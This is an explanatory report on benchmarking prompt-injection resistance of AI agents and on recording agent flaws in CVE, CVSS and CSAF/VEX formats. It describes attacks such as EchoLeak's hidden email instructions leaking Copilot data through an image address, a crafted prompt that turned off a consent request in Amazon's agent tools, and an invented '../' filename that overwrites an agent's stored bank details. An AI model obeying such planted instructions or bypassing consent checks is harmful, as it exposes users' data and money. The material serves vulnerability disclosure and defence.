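The choice of attacks can also change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier did worse on the 2,679 selected attacks. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those selected for working on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A developer could therefore get an excellent score by testing its model with attacks taken from a test of weaker models.

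OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Sol can't be validly compared with Anthropic's results for Opus 5, because the two developers test and report differently. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure. If that figure is the share of attacks the model resisted, 2.87% succeeded. Anthropic's card gives Opus 5 a rate of 0.2% for one attempt on Gray Swan's newer benchmark and 3.70% in the browser without safeguards. OpenAI's rate would be about 14 times the first figure but lower than the second. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had tested the earlier GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connectors (links to outside services) and published a single score, while Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported some results for repeated attempts.

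A shared test helps. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports these results:

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the test conditions differed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. That would tend to make the rivals' results look better. Anthropic also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

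Independent testing removes the developer's conflict of interest. Gray Swan has launched a public tracker that covers many developers' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate of success within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan works with the companies it rates and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's last place suggests that the partnership did not bias the results in its favour. Argon's 2.3% shouldn't be compared with Opus 5's earlier 2.0% unless the attacks were the same.

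### Whether to publish a rate at all

One objection is that a precise number invites false confidence. The Decoder used the word "solved" in its headline about Opus 5 because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but such a test can't show nearly that much. PYMNTS was more careful in *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, which described a 1% success rate in an earlier Anthropic result as a meaningful risk.

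Developers may also optimise for the test. An earlier Gray Swan competition produced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported that ten queries were enough to bring the success rate close to 100% for most models. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because its models were at or near the best possible score. Some of that improvement is probably real, but a high score can't show how much came from familiarity with the attacks. Organisers also give developers the attacks that succeeded against their models, so that developers can strengthen those models. Training on such data doesn't always help. Zorz reports a case in which including more injection attacks in training made agents easier to hijack.

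These are good reasons to replace the attacks regularly and to keep some of them secret. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates and have released only a small part of their attacks. But if the rate were withheld, deployers would see only entries such as "prompt injection controls: yes", which give them less information and at least as much false confidence. The difference between 2.3% and 94.3% is useful even if both numbers are rough. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that comparative tests can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt.

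A success rate reported with its test conditions can also support a decision about permissions. Suppose the invoice agent receives 200 malicious emails a year and obeys 0.5% of them. The company should expect about one successful attack a year, and the chance of at least one is about 63% if the attempts are independent. That is a strong reason to keep the payment approval step. A program that reads security records should not rank two agents whose attack sets, attempts or safeguards differ.

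The metadata should list attacks outside the test's scope as "not tested". Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, for example through an agent's memory. A low success rate in single-session tests therefore doesn't show whether an attacker could corrupt the bank details that the invoice agent remembers.

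## Describing a known vulnerability

An attack success rate measures how well an agent resists injection in general. When a researcher finds a specific way to attack one product, everyone who runs that product needs to hear about the flaw under the same name. CVE records give flaws in ordinary software a shared name. Some agents and AI assistants already have CVE records, but the format suits some of their flaws much better than others.

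### The fields of an ordinary record

GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage code, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). *Common Weakness Enumeration*, an online listing by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), records the flaw.

The identifier is CVE-2024-3303. The year in it can be earlier than the date of publication, and GitLab's record came out in February 2025.

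The vulnerability affects three ranges of versions: from 16.0 to before 17.6.5, from 17.7 to before 17.7.4, and from 17.8 to before 17.8.2. A program can compare an installed version with these ranges, as it could with LiteLLM. The version that ends each range contains the fix, so a customer running 17.7.2 knows to install 17.7.4.

The weakness class is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which means that the product puts untrusted text into a prompt without making it harmless. A security team can use the class to look for similar flaws in other products.

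A record usually also has a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and what damage would follow.

The references link to the evidence. GitLab's record links to its own issue tracker and to a report on the bug-bounty site HackerOne. Both links are tagged "permissions-required", so most customers can't read them.

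### Who assigns the identifiers

MITRE runs the CVE Program with backing from CISA, but most identifiers come from organisations that the programme has authorised as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Each CNA assigns identifiers within its own scope, which for Microsoft, for example, is flaws in Microsoft products. According to TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that works on agent security, has become a CNA but so far covers only its own software tools.

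If a flaw falls outside every CNA's scope, a researcher can go to a CNA of last resort. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, a CNA of last resort may save effort by not notifying suppliers that aren't CNAs themselves. A CNA that covers the product has a right of first refusal, with time limits. The developer of a flawed agent is therefore often the first to decide whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability, and it has an interest in saying no, though it also knows the product best.

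Other organisations can add to a published record. NIST, which maintains the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), may add its own severity score, and CISA may add an assessment of whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. Aim Labs, which found it, showed that an attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into the address of an image. The browser then leaked the data by loading the image, without the employee having to click on anything.

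The copy of the record in GCVE (2025), a European database that republishes CVE and NVD data, has these entries:

| Field | Entry | What a deployer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | How to find other notices about the flaw |
| Description | One sentence on "Ai command injection" that discloses information over a network | The general kind of attack |
| Affected versions | "-" | Nothing |
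| Weakness class | CWE-74, injection | That untrusted input is involved |
| Severity | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD | That it is serious |
| References | Microsoft's advisory; Aim Labs' page | Where to read more |
| Fix | "Official fix", coded in the severity data | That Microsoft has fixed it, but not when |
| Tag | "exclusively-hosted-service" | That customers have no software to patch |

The record served its basic purpose, since anyone who searches for the identifier will find the same flaw. In its entry, dated three days after publication, CISA reported no exploitation, so EchoLeak was a serious vulnerability with no known incident.

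The version field is the biggest problem. In the machine-readable part of the record, the affected range begins at "-" and has no end. A program that applied it literally would flag every Copilot customer forever, including those who signed up after the fix. Microsoft reserved the identifier on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June, but a customer can't determine from either date when its data was exposed.

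The description also leaves out almost everything that makes EchoLeak an agent flaw. It doesn't mention email, hidden instructions or the image, so a deployer can't tell from it whether blocking outside mail or remote images would have helped. To find out, they have to follow the link to Aim Labs in the CVE Program's part of the record, because Microsoft's part links only to Microsoft.

The EchoLeak record's weakness class is also too broad. The record now lists CWE-74, which covers many kinds of injection. An earlier copy from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists CWE-77, command injection. CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, would have been more precise, and GitLab had used it four months before Microsoft published the EchoLeak record. A team that searches for prompt injection flaws by class will find GitLab's but miss EchoLeak.

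### Two severity scores for one flaw

Microsoft and NVD agree on how easy EchoLeak was to exploit. An attacker could work over a network, without special conditions, a login or any action by the user. In CVSS version 3.1, each of these answers has a fixed weight, and together they give an exploitability figure of

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

They disagree about the damage:

| | Microsoft | NVD |
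|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Loss of integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | None (0) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The formula first combines the three losses:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

This gives 0.657 with Microsoft's answers and 0.56 with NVD's. The next step depends on the scope, meaning whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. If it doesn't, the score is

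6.42 × *L* + 3.887

NVD's result is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. If the damage does spread, the formula becomes

1.08 × (7.52(*L* − 0.029) − 3.25(*L* − 0.02)^15 + 3.887)

Microsoft's result is 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. Scope matters more than the integrity rating, since adopting only Microsoft's answer on scope would have raised NVD's score to 8.6, compared with 8.2 for adopting only its integrity rating.

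For an agent, the scope is a matter of opinion. Copilot's purpose is to read mail and documents held in other programs, so a reviewer could count stolen documents as part of Copilot or as another system's data. Neither answer is obviously wrong. (Version 4.0 of CVSS drops the question and rates damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately.)

A base score also doesn't reflect how much one customer's agent can reach. CVSS has optional environmental metrics for this. For example, a company whose Copilot can access nothing more sensitive than lunch menus could lower the confidentiality rating in Microsoft's calculation to "Low", which would reduce the score from 9.3 to 7.2. That still seems high for such harmless data, but the adjustment is in the right direction, and a deployer with a good security record has the facts to make it.

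In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) argue that adjusting CVSS is not enough. It has no measure for a bad decision that neither leaks data nor breaks the system, and a fixed score goes out of date if the system keeps learning. They suggest automatic rescoring when behaviour changes, and new metrics such as resistance to data poisoning. They admit that nobody yet knows how to measure the new metrics consistently across applications, or how often to rescore.

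OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents that combines the CVSS score with ratings for traits such as autonomy, tool use and memory. These traits affect how much damage a vulnerability can do, but they differ between deployments of the same agent, so a developer can't rate them once for all its customers. The disagreement between Dutta and Moharir's two scorers is also a reason to be cautious about any single score for agents. Whichever system a record uses, the record should include the answers behind the score and the name of whoever gave them, so that a deployer can change the answers that don't apply.

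### Where agents strain the format

Some agent flaws fit the format very well because they occur in software with numbered versions and have an ordinary fix. In August 2026, a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's package of tools for agents, received the identifier CVE-2026-78379. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, one of the tools runs Python code and normally asks a person for consent first. An attacker could write a prompt that made the agent call this tool through another one, "batch", with a setting that turned off the consent request. The flaw affects versions before 0.8.5, and upgrading fixes it.

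The Amazon case also shows that a flaw can depend on several parts, since the attack needs the batch tool, the Python tool and a model that follows the crafted prompt. One version number was enough to describe the flaw because both tools come in the same package. If they had come from different suppliers, the record would have had to specify that the danger arises only when an agent has both. The format can link products with a logical "and", but only if they have CPE names, which permissions, system prompts and switched-off approval steps lack. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys called for records to represent chains of vulnerabilities better. He was speaking about software in general, but agents need this improvement more than most software does.

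Another difficulty is that a fix may only make the attack succeed less often. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, contrast ordinary bugs, which developers can usually repair, with attacks on AI models, where each defence tends to lead to new attacks that get around it. A status of "resolved" doesn't show whether the developer blocked the attack route completely, for example by no longer loading outside images, or only trained the model to resist the attack more often. In the second case, the record should give the attack's success rate before and after the training.

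Responsibility for a vulnerability is harder to settle for an AI agent than for a software library. People inside companies tend to assume that security is another team's job, according to research cited by Bieringer and colleagues, who expect AI to make this worse because causes are so hard to trace. A bad output may come from polluted training data, reused model weights or faulty code, and it may be impossible to prove which. Tracing the cause is harder still when an agent combines several models. If the cause is a deployer's own choice, such as giving a calendar bot access to everyone's meetings, there may be no flawed product to put in a CVE record. Members of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, have noted that attackers increasingly exploit configurations, and that the industry has nothing like CVE for identifying and communicating these on a large scale.

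Finally, outsiders often can't check a claim about a closed model. Bieringer and colleagues propose that the reporter identify the root cause and reproduce it on a public model, so that the owner doesn't have to reveal its own. Their example is a string of text that makes a language model repeat sensitive training data. Other developers could try the same kind of string on their models. This is a sensible way to warn people, but a failed reproduction wouldn't prove much, because attacks that work on one model often fail on another.

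### Proposed fields for AI vulnerabilities

Fazelnia and colleagues propose a separate Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Database (AIVD) with 15 minimum fields per record:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identification | AI-CVE ID, vendor, reported by, report date, references, status |
| What it affects | AI model details, affected software and products |
| The flaw | Weakness type, root cause, exploitability, description |
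| Consequences | Impact, severity scores |
| Remedy | Mitigation |

Most of these fields have a counterpart in an ordinary CVE record. The main additions are the model details and the root cause, and both would have improved the EchoLeak record. A root-cause field would have been the natural place to explain that Copilot obeyed text in an email. But the list, which predates most of the current interest in agents, has no separate field for an agent's tools, permissions or approval steps.

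The paper's worked example describes an attack on two hosted machine-learning services, from Google and Amazon, in which an attacker queries a model to find out whether a certain person's data was used to train it. The version field contains only a year, "2017". The status is "Resolved with defensive techniques", without a test result. The severity is 9.0 out of 10, although the paper says that reliable scoring for AI remains an open problem. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak has the same gaps, so adding AI-specific fields doesn't by itself produce the missing information.

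They also want an AI version of the CWE list, built around four broad weaknesses:

- checks that fail to keep malicious data out
- data handling that doesn't filter out noise and small manipulations
- learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead
- missing or poor privacy safeguards

EchoLeak could reasonably go under the first, the second or the fourth. CWE-1427 is much more precise and is already in MITRE's list. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, the CWE project's AI working group contributed to it, and MITRE was still revising it in April 2026 (CIRCL, *Common Weakness Enumeration*). Adding more entries like this would be better than creating a second list, because a company could then search for all of its flaws in one vocabulary. Developers also have to use these entries. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a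 multi-agent system to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. If every record had a precise weakness class, much of that sorting would be a simple search.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, calls for a standard AI flaw report that outside researchers can send to developers, and for a way to pass reports on to everyone else the flaw may affect. The flaw doesn't have to be a security vulnerability. This is useful for agents because a researcher who sees an agent forward private messages may not know whether an attacker was involved, and shouldn't have to work that out before reporting it. The security team can decide later whether the report needs a CVE identifier.

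### The CVE Program's position on AI flaws

A 2024 revision made the programme's rules technology-neutral, so they apply to AI as well as cloud services, according to notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop. It is less clear what counts as an AI vulnerability. The programme's AI working group surveyed its members on which cases deserved an identifier, and the answers were "surprisingly mixed", as recorded in CVE Program (2025) minutes from that January.

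By October the working group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that the playbook covers prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, and that the group thinks most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The Board asked for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses. The forum in July 2026 dealt mostly with the large number of bugs that AI tools are finding in ordinary software, and participants reached no clear consensus on how far the programme should change.

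NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument for the working group's view. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. If an attacker enters commands in the search box and the website passes them on, the database runs them as designed, so the flaw is in the website. For a proposed model CVE, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security property, and whether the problem is unique enough to that model for an identifier to help users fix it. It thinks the answers are almost always no. The possible exception is a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned, because users can then look for and remove the specific file that contains the bad weights.

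EchoLeak fits this rule because its identifier is assigned to Copilot, not to the language model inside it. The rule also helps prevent useless records, such as "this model is susceptible to prompt injection", which would apply to every model on the market and which no one could act on.

The database comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because a website's programmers can correct the cause by keeping commands and data apart, while an agent's developer can't do so reliably and can only limit the damage. Because NVIDIA's rule assigns identifiers to applications, a new attack that works on a popular model could also lead to dozens of identifiers, one for each agent, with nothing to show that they share a cause. If each record named the model in a separate field, security teams could search by model.

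### Extending CVE or building a separate register

Bieringer and colleagues argue for a new body because they think adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail". Ordinary reporting records which vulnerabilities exist, but the general weaknesses of AI models are already well known, so the new body would instead collect evidence of which ones attackers exploit and how. They expect far more reports than in ordinary security, because an attack can consist of a single input. The reports would also contain more detail, some of it confidential. An independent party could hold this information, publish only summaries and certify that a flaw shown on a public model matches one in a private model. Bieringer and colleagues don't want a national government in charge, and point to MITRE's warning that US funding for CVE was running out.

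One survey covered nine existing collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The OECD's has more than 4,500 entries, but it draws on research papers and media reports. AVID, a self-described AI vulnerability database, had 53 entries. Only three of the nine took direct submissions. The field may badly need a proper register. Alternatively, the problem may be that few researchers report to the registers that already exist, in which case a tenth might not attract more reports.

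The case for extending CVE is mainly practical. Security teams already have software that reads CVE records, and many agent flaws, like the one in Amazon's tools, are in packages that this software can find. With two registers, a researcher would have to decide where EchoLeak belonged before anyone could look it up, and some flaws would end up in both under different names. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for building AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program. (The company is not of one mind. Nicole Nichols, who works there, is a co-author of the paper by Bieringer and colleagues.)

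The best-supported objection is that the CVE Program is already overloaded. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Some participants in the July forum described at least a tenfold increase in reports, along with backlogs and burnout. Submitting large numbers of individual prompts would make this much worse. But a separate register would need people with the same rare skills to check its reports, and would probably have to hire them from the same places.

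CVE seems the better place for a flaw in an identified product, hosted or not. It already covers such flaws, and the weaknesses of the EchoLeak record came largely from how Microsoft filled it in. A separate repository could hold collections of attacks, with links to any related CVE records, because thousands of prompts don't each need an identifier. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations share harmful inputs in batches, which would give developers time to prepare and spread the cost of testing. An independent body could run the repository and verify claims about closed models without taking over the naming of vulnerabilities.

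A security team needs much the same information whichever body publishes it:

| What the record needs | What EchoLeak's record has |
|---|---|
| One identifier, with links to entries in other registers | A CVE identifier |
| Affected versions, or the dates of exposure for a hosted service | A dash |
| Where the attacker's text enters, and what the agent then does | "Over a network"; disclosure of information |
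| The parts involved, including the model, and who is responsible for each | Copilot and Microsoft only |
| The permissions and settings that make the attack possible | Nothing |
| A specific weakness class | A broad one |
| The fix, who must apply it, and test results from before and after | An official fix to a hosted service, with no test results |
| Severity, with the answers behind it and the name of the scorer | Two scores, with both sets of answers |

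Developers won't know all of this on the first day, and waiting for a complete record would leave deployers exposed for longer. They should publish the identifier and the affected product first, mark the rest as unknown and fill it in as they learn more, starting with the permissions and settings. Suppose a flaw in a file server matters only when an agent can overwrite files. The company with the invoice agent can then see from its own record that it has to act, while a company whose agent can only read files can wait for the routine update.

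## Passing a vulnerability notice from developer to deployer

Neither company can make that comparison until it receives the notice, which several people must first pass on. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in file-manager-mcp, the invoice agent's file server. (The server, the flaw and the people are all invented.) The server should write only inside one permitted folder. It checks that every path begins with "/invoices" but doesn't check for "../", which means "go up one folder". An attachment named "../memory/suppliers.json" is therefore saved outside that folder and overwrites the bank details in the agent's memory. The attack needs write access, and version 1.2.2 fixes the flaw.

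### From the private report to the response

| Step | Metadata it needs | Where the notice can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | A security contact; the product, version and settings; steps to repeat the attack | Nobody reads the mailbox, or the report goes to the wrong supplier |
| Triage | The owner of each part; the number of attempts and successes | The developer can't repeat the attack, or blames the model |
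| Fix | The first affected and first fixed versions; a retest | The developer releases the fix as a routine update |
| Advisory | An identifier, affected versions, conditions and remedy | The developer doesn't publish, or publishes only prose |
| Inventory check | The same identifiers in the deployer's records | The part is missing from the records or has another name there |
| Response | The agent's owner, permissions and off switch | The alert reaches a team that isn't allowed to change the agent |

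Triage (deciding whether a report is genuine and how urgent it is) is harder for agents because the attack usually passes through a model. If the attack works 15% of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has about a 20% chance of never seeing it work. The researcher should report how many attempts succeeded. Sending the bad file name straight to the file server, without a model, helps even more because it works every time and shows that the fault is in the server's code.

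The developer may also choose not to publish a notice. According to CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023), whether and when to issue such information is a business decision for most suppliers. If the file server's developer releases 1.2.2 without an advisory, deployers have no reason to install it quickly. Companies that sell the server as part of a larger product also have to learn of the flaw and tell their own customers.

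### What CSAF and VEX carry

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a JSON format that lets programs read security advisories. The standards consortium OASIS approved version 2.0 in November 2022 (OASIS, 2022) and announced in May 2025 that it had become an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153 (OASIS, 2025). OASIS released the second draft of the next version, *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), for public review early this year.

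An advisory in this format has three main parts. The first covers the document itself, including its publisher, revision history and limits on sharing. The second is a "product tree" that identifies the products and versions by package URL, CPE name or hash. The third lists the vulnerabilities and gives the identifiers, weakness classes, product statuses and available remedies for each.

The standard also covers delivery. The first draft of version 2.1, OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), has requirements for signatures, feeds of new advisories and a file, kept in a standard place, that describes the publisher's feeds. A deployer's software can use these to find new advisories automatically. The draft also defines a type of program that matches advisories against SBOMs, which is most of what the invoice company needs.

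VEX, which is available as a profile of CSAF, answers a narrower question, namely whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. The question matters because most matches between an SBOM and a vulnerability database are harmless. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI*, pass on an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in an SBOM's components can't be exploited in the finished product. VEX has four statuses:

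| Status | Meaning | Example with the file server |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Attackers can't exploit the vulnerability in this product | A product that includes the server without its writing functions |
| Affected | They can, and the customer should act | Version 1.2.1 |
| Fixed | This version contains the fix | Version 1.2.2 |
| Under investigation | The supplier doesn't know yet | A larger product that includes the server, on the first day |

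According to CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022), a given version of a product can have only one status for a particular vulnerability.

Suppliers don't all use the statuses the same way. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* says the company's hardened images never use "fixed", because scanners may handle it inconsistently. If Docker has added a patch to an older version, it reports "not affected" and gives the patch as the reason, so a deployer that counts products marked "fixed" would miss these patched images.

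### The five reasons for "not affected"

A supplier that reports "not affected" can add a standard justification. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) defines five:

| Justification | What the supplier claims | CISA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Component_not_present | The product doesn't contain the component | A product with no Java code can't contain Log4j |
| Vulnerable_code_not_present | The component is there without the faulty code | The compiler removed the function |
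| Vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path | The product never runs the faulty code | A program used OpenSSL only for random numbers, so the Heartbleed flaw didn't affect it |
| Vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary | The code may run, but an attacker can't make it do harm | A logging function runs only after a hardware failure |
| Inline_mitigations_already_exist | An attacker could reach the code, but a built-in protection stops the attack | Another part of the product cleans the input first |

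DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, advises users to consider the reasons in roughly this order because the earlier ones are stronger claims and easier to verify. Anyone can check whether a package is present, but the last two reasons depend on an expert's analysis of how the product works. CISA says that every justification is an assertion that readers may accept or reject.

The third reason, that the vulnerable code is never run, is difficult to apply to agents. An ordinary program's code determines which functions it can call, but an agent's model chooses its tools while it is running. A single email may lead it to call a tool it has never used. The developer can safely give this reason only if the agent's software doesn't offer the vulnerable tool to the model.

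### Why adversary control is hard to rule out

According to CISA, the fourth reason applies only if an attacker can't use the vulnerable code without exploiting at least one other vulnerability. The file server's developer can't establish this just by pointing out that the model supplies the file names and outsiders never talk to the server, because the invoice agent saves attachments under the names their senders chose. Even if the agent made up its own names, an email could contain a hidden instruction to use a particular one.

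Prompt injection should not count as the "other vulnerability" in CISA's test, although the developer could argue that an attacker would need it first, and the wording arguably allows this reading. Treating text as instructions is a general weakness that every current model has to some degree, not a separate flaw that might soon be fixed. If it counted, suppliers could declare almost any flaw in a tool harmless as long as a model stood between the tool and the public. Deployers would then see "not affected" beside flaws that an attacker could reach by sending enough emails.

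SPDX's *VexJustificationType* makes the claim even easier to make, because it requires only that an attacker cannot mount "any anticipated attack". A developer who has never considered that an invoice could contain hidden instructions could truthfully claim to meet that requirement.

The claim can be true for an agent if ordinary code determines the dangerous value. CISA's examples include a fixed setting that keeps user input from reaching the vulnerable function. If the file server gave every new file a random name instead of using the model's output, no email could affect the path.

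The fifth reason doesn't apply to most agent safeguards either. CISA requires a built-in protection that completely prevents exploitation through known routes and that users can't configure or disable. An injection filter that stops 99% of attacks doesn't qualify because some still succeed, and a read-only setting doesn't qualify because the deployer can change it. The developer should therefore list version 1.2.1 as affected and say that the attack needs write access.

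A wrong justification can be hard to notice later. When DefectDojo, a program that collects security findings, imports a VEX statement that an adversary can't control the code, it records the finding as a false positive. It keeps the reason in the finding's description, but a busy team is unlikely to read descriptions of false positives.

### Matching a notice against the inventory

Once the advisory arrives, the deployer's software compares it with the security record of each agent. This procedure assumes that the flaw has one affected range and that an attack needs every listed condition:

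```
for each agent in inventory:
  for each part in agent.parts:
    if part.id is not in notice.ids: skip
    if part.version is unknown:          status = under investigation
    else if part.version >= notice.fixed:    status = fixed
    else if part.version < notice.introduced: status = not affected
    else if any notice.condition is false:   status = not affected
    else if any notice.condition is unknown: status = under investigation
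    else:                                status = affected
    save status, reason and date

queue = agents that are affected or under investigation
sort queue by: reads outsiders' text,
               most damaging action it can take alone,
               sensitivity of its data
notify each agent's owner, in that order
```

The conditions are the permissions and settings that make the attack possible, in this case only write access. The result applies to one deployment, so it can differ from the developer's status without contradicting it. Version 1.2.1 is affected as a product, but an agent that can only read files isn't currently affected.

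The "not affected" status needs an expiry condition. DevGuard warns that the justification silently becomes false if someone later removes a mitigation. The program should store "file access is read-only" as the reason and repeat the check whenever the file access field changes, even without a new advisory.

The ranking compares one property at a time instead of adding up points. This avoids some of the trouble Dutta and Moharir's two scorers had, although someone still has to decide which actions are most damaging. Agents with unknown versions stay in the queue, because otherwise the least complete records would produce the fewest alerts.

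The 2025 draft of CSAF has fields for versions, severity and remedies, but none for the permissions an attack requires. The developer would have to write "requires write access" in a note, and someone at the deployer would have to turn this into a condition manually. A typed field for required permissions would be a small addition to the format and would save every deployer this work.

### The invoice agent and its neighbours

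Suppose the advisory says that versions from 1.1.0 to before 1.2.2 are affected, and that the invoice company has five agents with the file server:

| Agent | Version | File access | Who can send it text | Status | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1.2.1 | Read and write | Anyone with email | Affected | 1 |
| Recruitment | Unknown | Read and write | Job applicants | Under investigation | 2 |
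| Coding | 1.2.0 | Read and write, in a sandbox | Employees | Affected | 3 |
| Policy search | 1.2.1 | Read only | Employees | Not affected while read-only | – |
| Payroll | 1.2.2 | Read and write | Employees | Fixed | – |

A program that compared only version numbers would flag the invoice, coding and policy agents equally and would not flag the recruitment agent. By also checking permissions, the company can see that the policy agent can wait for a routine update. The recruitment agent takes priority over the coding agent because it reads documents written by strangers, though its owner may find within minutes that it already has version 1.2.2.

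The invoice agent comes first because the flaw could also undermine the payment approval. The agent's record lists /invoices as the only place it can write to, but this is no longer true. Replacing a supplier's stored bank details or a stored invoice could lead the finance team to approve a false payment.

The company should remove the agent's write access first, so employees will have to save attachments by hand for a while. It can then install 1.2.2, try the bad file name again and restore write access. The update doesn't undo earlier damage, so the security team also has to search the logs of tool calls for names containing "../" and compare the stored bank details with a trusted copy. The logs go back only 12 months, so they can't rule out an earlier attack if the company installed 1.1.0 before then.

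### Agentic AIBOMs

Two 2026 papers by the same four researchers try to automate more of this work. The first, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026), proposes a bill of materials that small programs update while the software runs. One program lists the components before the run and searches more thoroughly if the list seems less than 95% complete. Another tracks which libraries actually load. A third decides whether each known vulnerability matters under the local restrictions.

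The word "agentic" is misleading here. The three programs follow fixed rules, and the test workloads were data analyses in R and Python, such as anonymising a dataset. None of these was a language-model agent with tools. "MCP" is also a confusing name, because in this paper it stands for "Model-Container Profiler" and is unrelated to MCP servers.

In repeated runs, the system reproduced 98.6% of the outputs, software environments and vulnerability statuses, compared with 87.4% for ReproZip, the best of three older tools. The older tools weren't designed to assign vulnerability statuses, so Radanliev and colleagues also report separate measures, on which the new system gave the same status in every repeat. This shows consistency, but a system that made the same mistake every time would also score 100%.

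A scan of the project's folder found a vulnerability in version 2.7.1 of torch, a machine-learning library, while a scan of the project's SBOM found none. The two scans had covered different sets of packages. A security team can therefore rely on a clean SBOM scan only if the SBOM describes the software that is running.

The system also uses its own statuses. It has no "fixed" status, and it divides "affected" into "mitigated" and "requires review". These two statuses would suit the policy search agent, but other companies' software won't recognise them. The system can't yet import suppliers' CSAF advisories in full, so it would need another program to receive the notice about the file server.

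### Automated CSAF-VEX advisories

The second paper, *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI*, comes closer to the matching procedure. Its system treats a vulnerability as exploitable only if the vulnerable component is present, the software used it during an observed run, and local restrictions would not block the attack. The system then writes a signed CSAF-VEX advisory. For example, an agent is listed as "not affected" by a flaw in a web library if it made no outside connections and the network rules forbid them.

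Radanliev and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 component entries in simulated agent workloads of 50, 500 and 5,000 components. They call the workloads synthetic in their abstract, although about 62% of the entries came from real container images and public SBOMs. Their baseline was static matching, which flags every component with a known vulnerability.

| Measure | Static matching | New system |
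|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flagged cases that were right | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall: share of affected cases found | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1: combines the two | 0.78 | 0.93 |

F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so a high score requires both to be high. The paper also reports up to 42% fewer false positives than static matching, and says the extra information about models, prompts and tools changed the outcome in 31% of AI-specific cases.

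No outside party had determined which vulnerabilities were exploitable. The test took its "correct" answers from the paper's own rules, so these results show only how well a trained classifier agreed with those rules. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge this and present the work as evidence of feasibility. Twelve experts also reviewed 250 advisories. The paper reports strong agreement among them (κ = 0.81) but doesn't give the share of advisories they judged correct.

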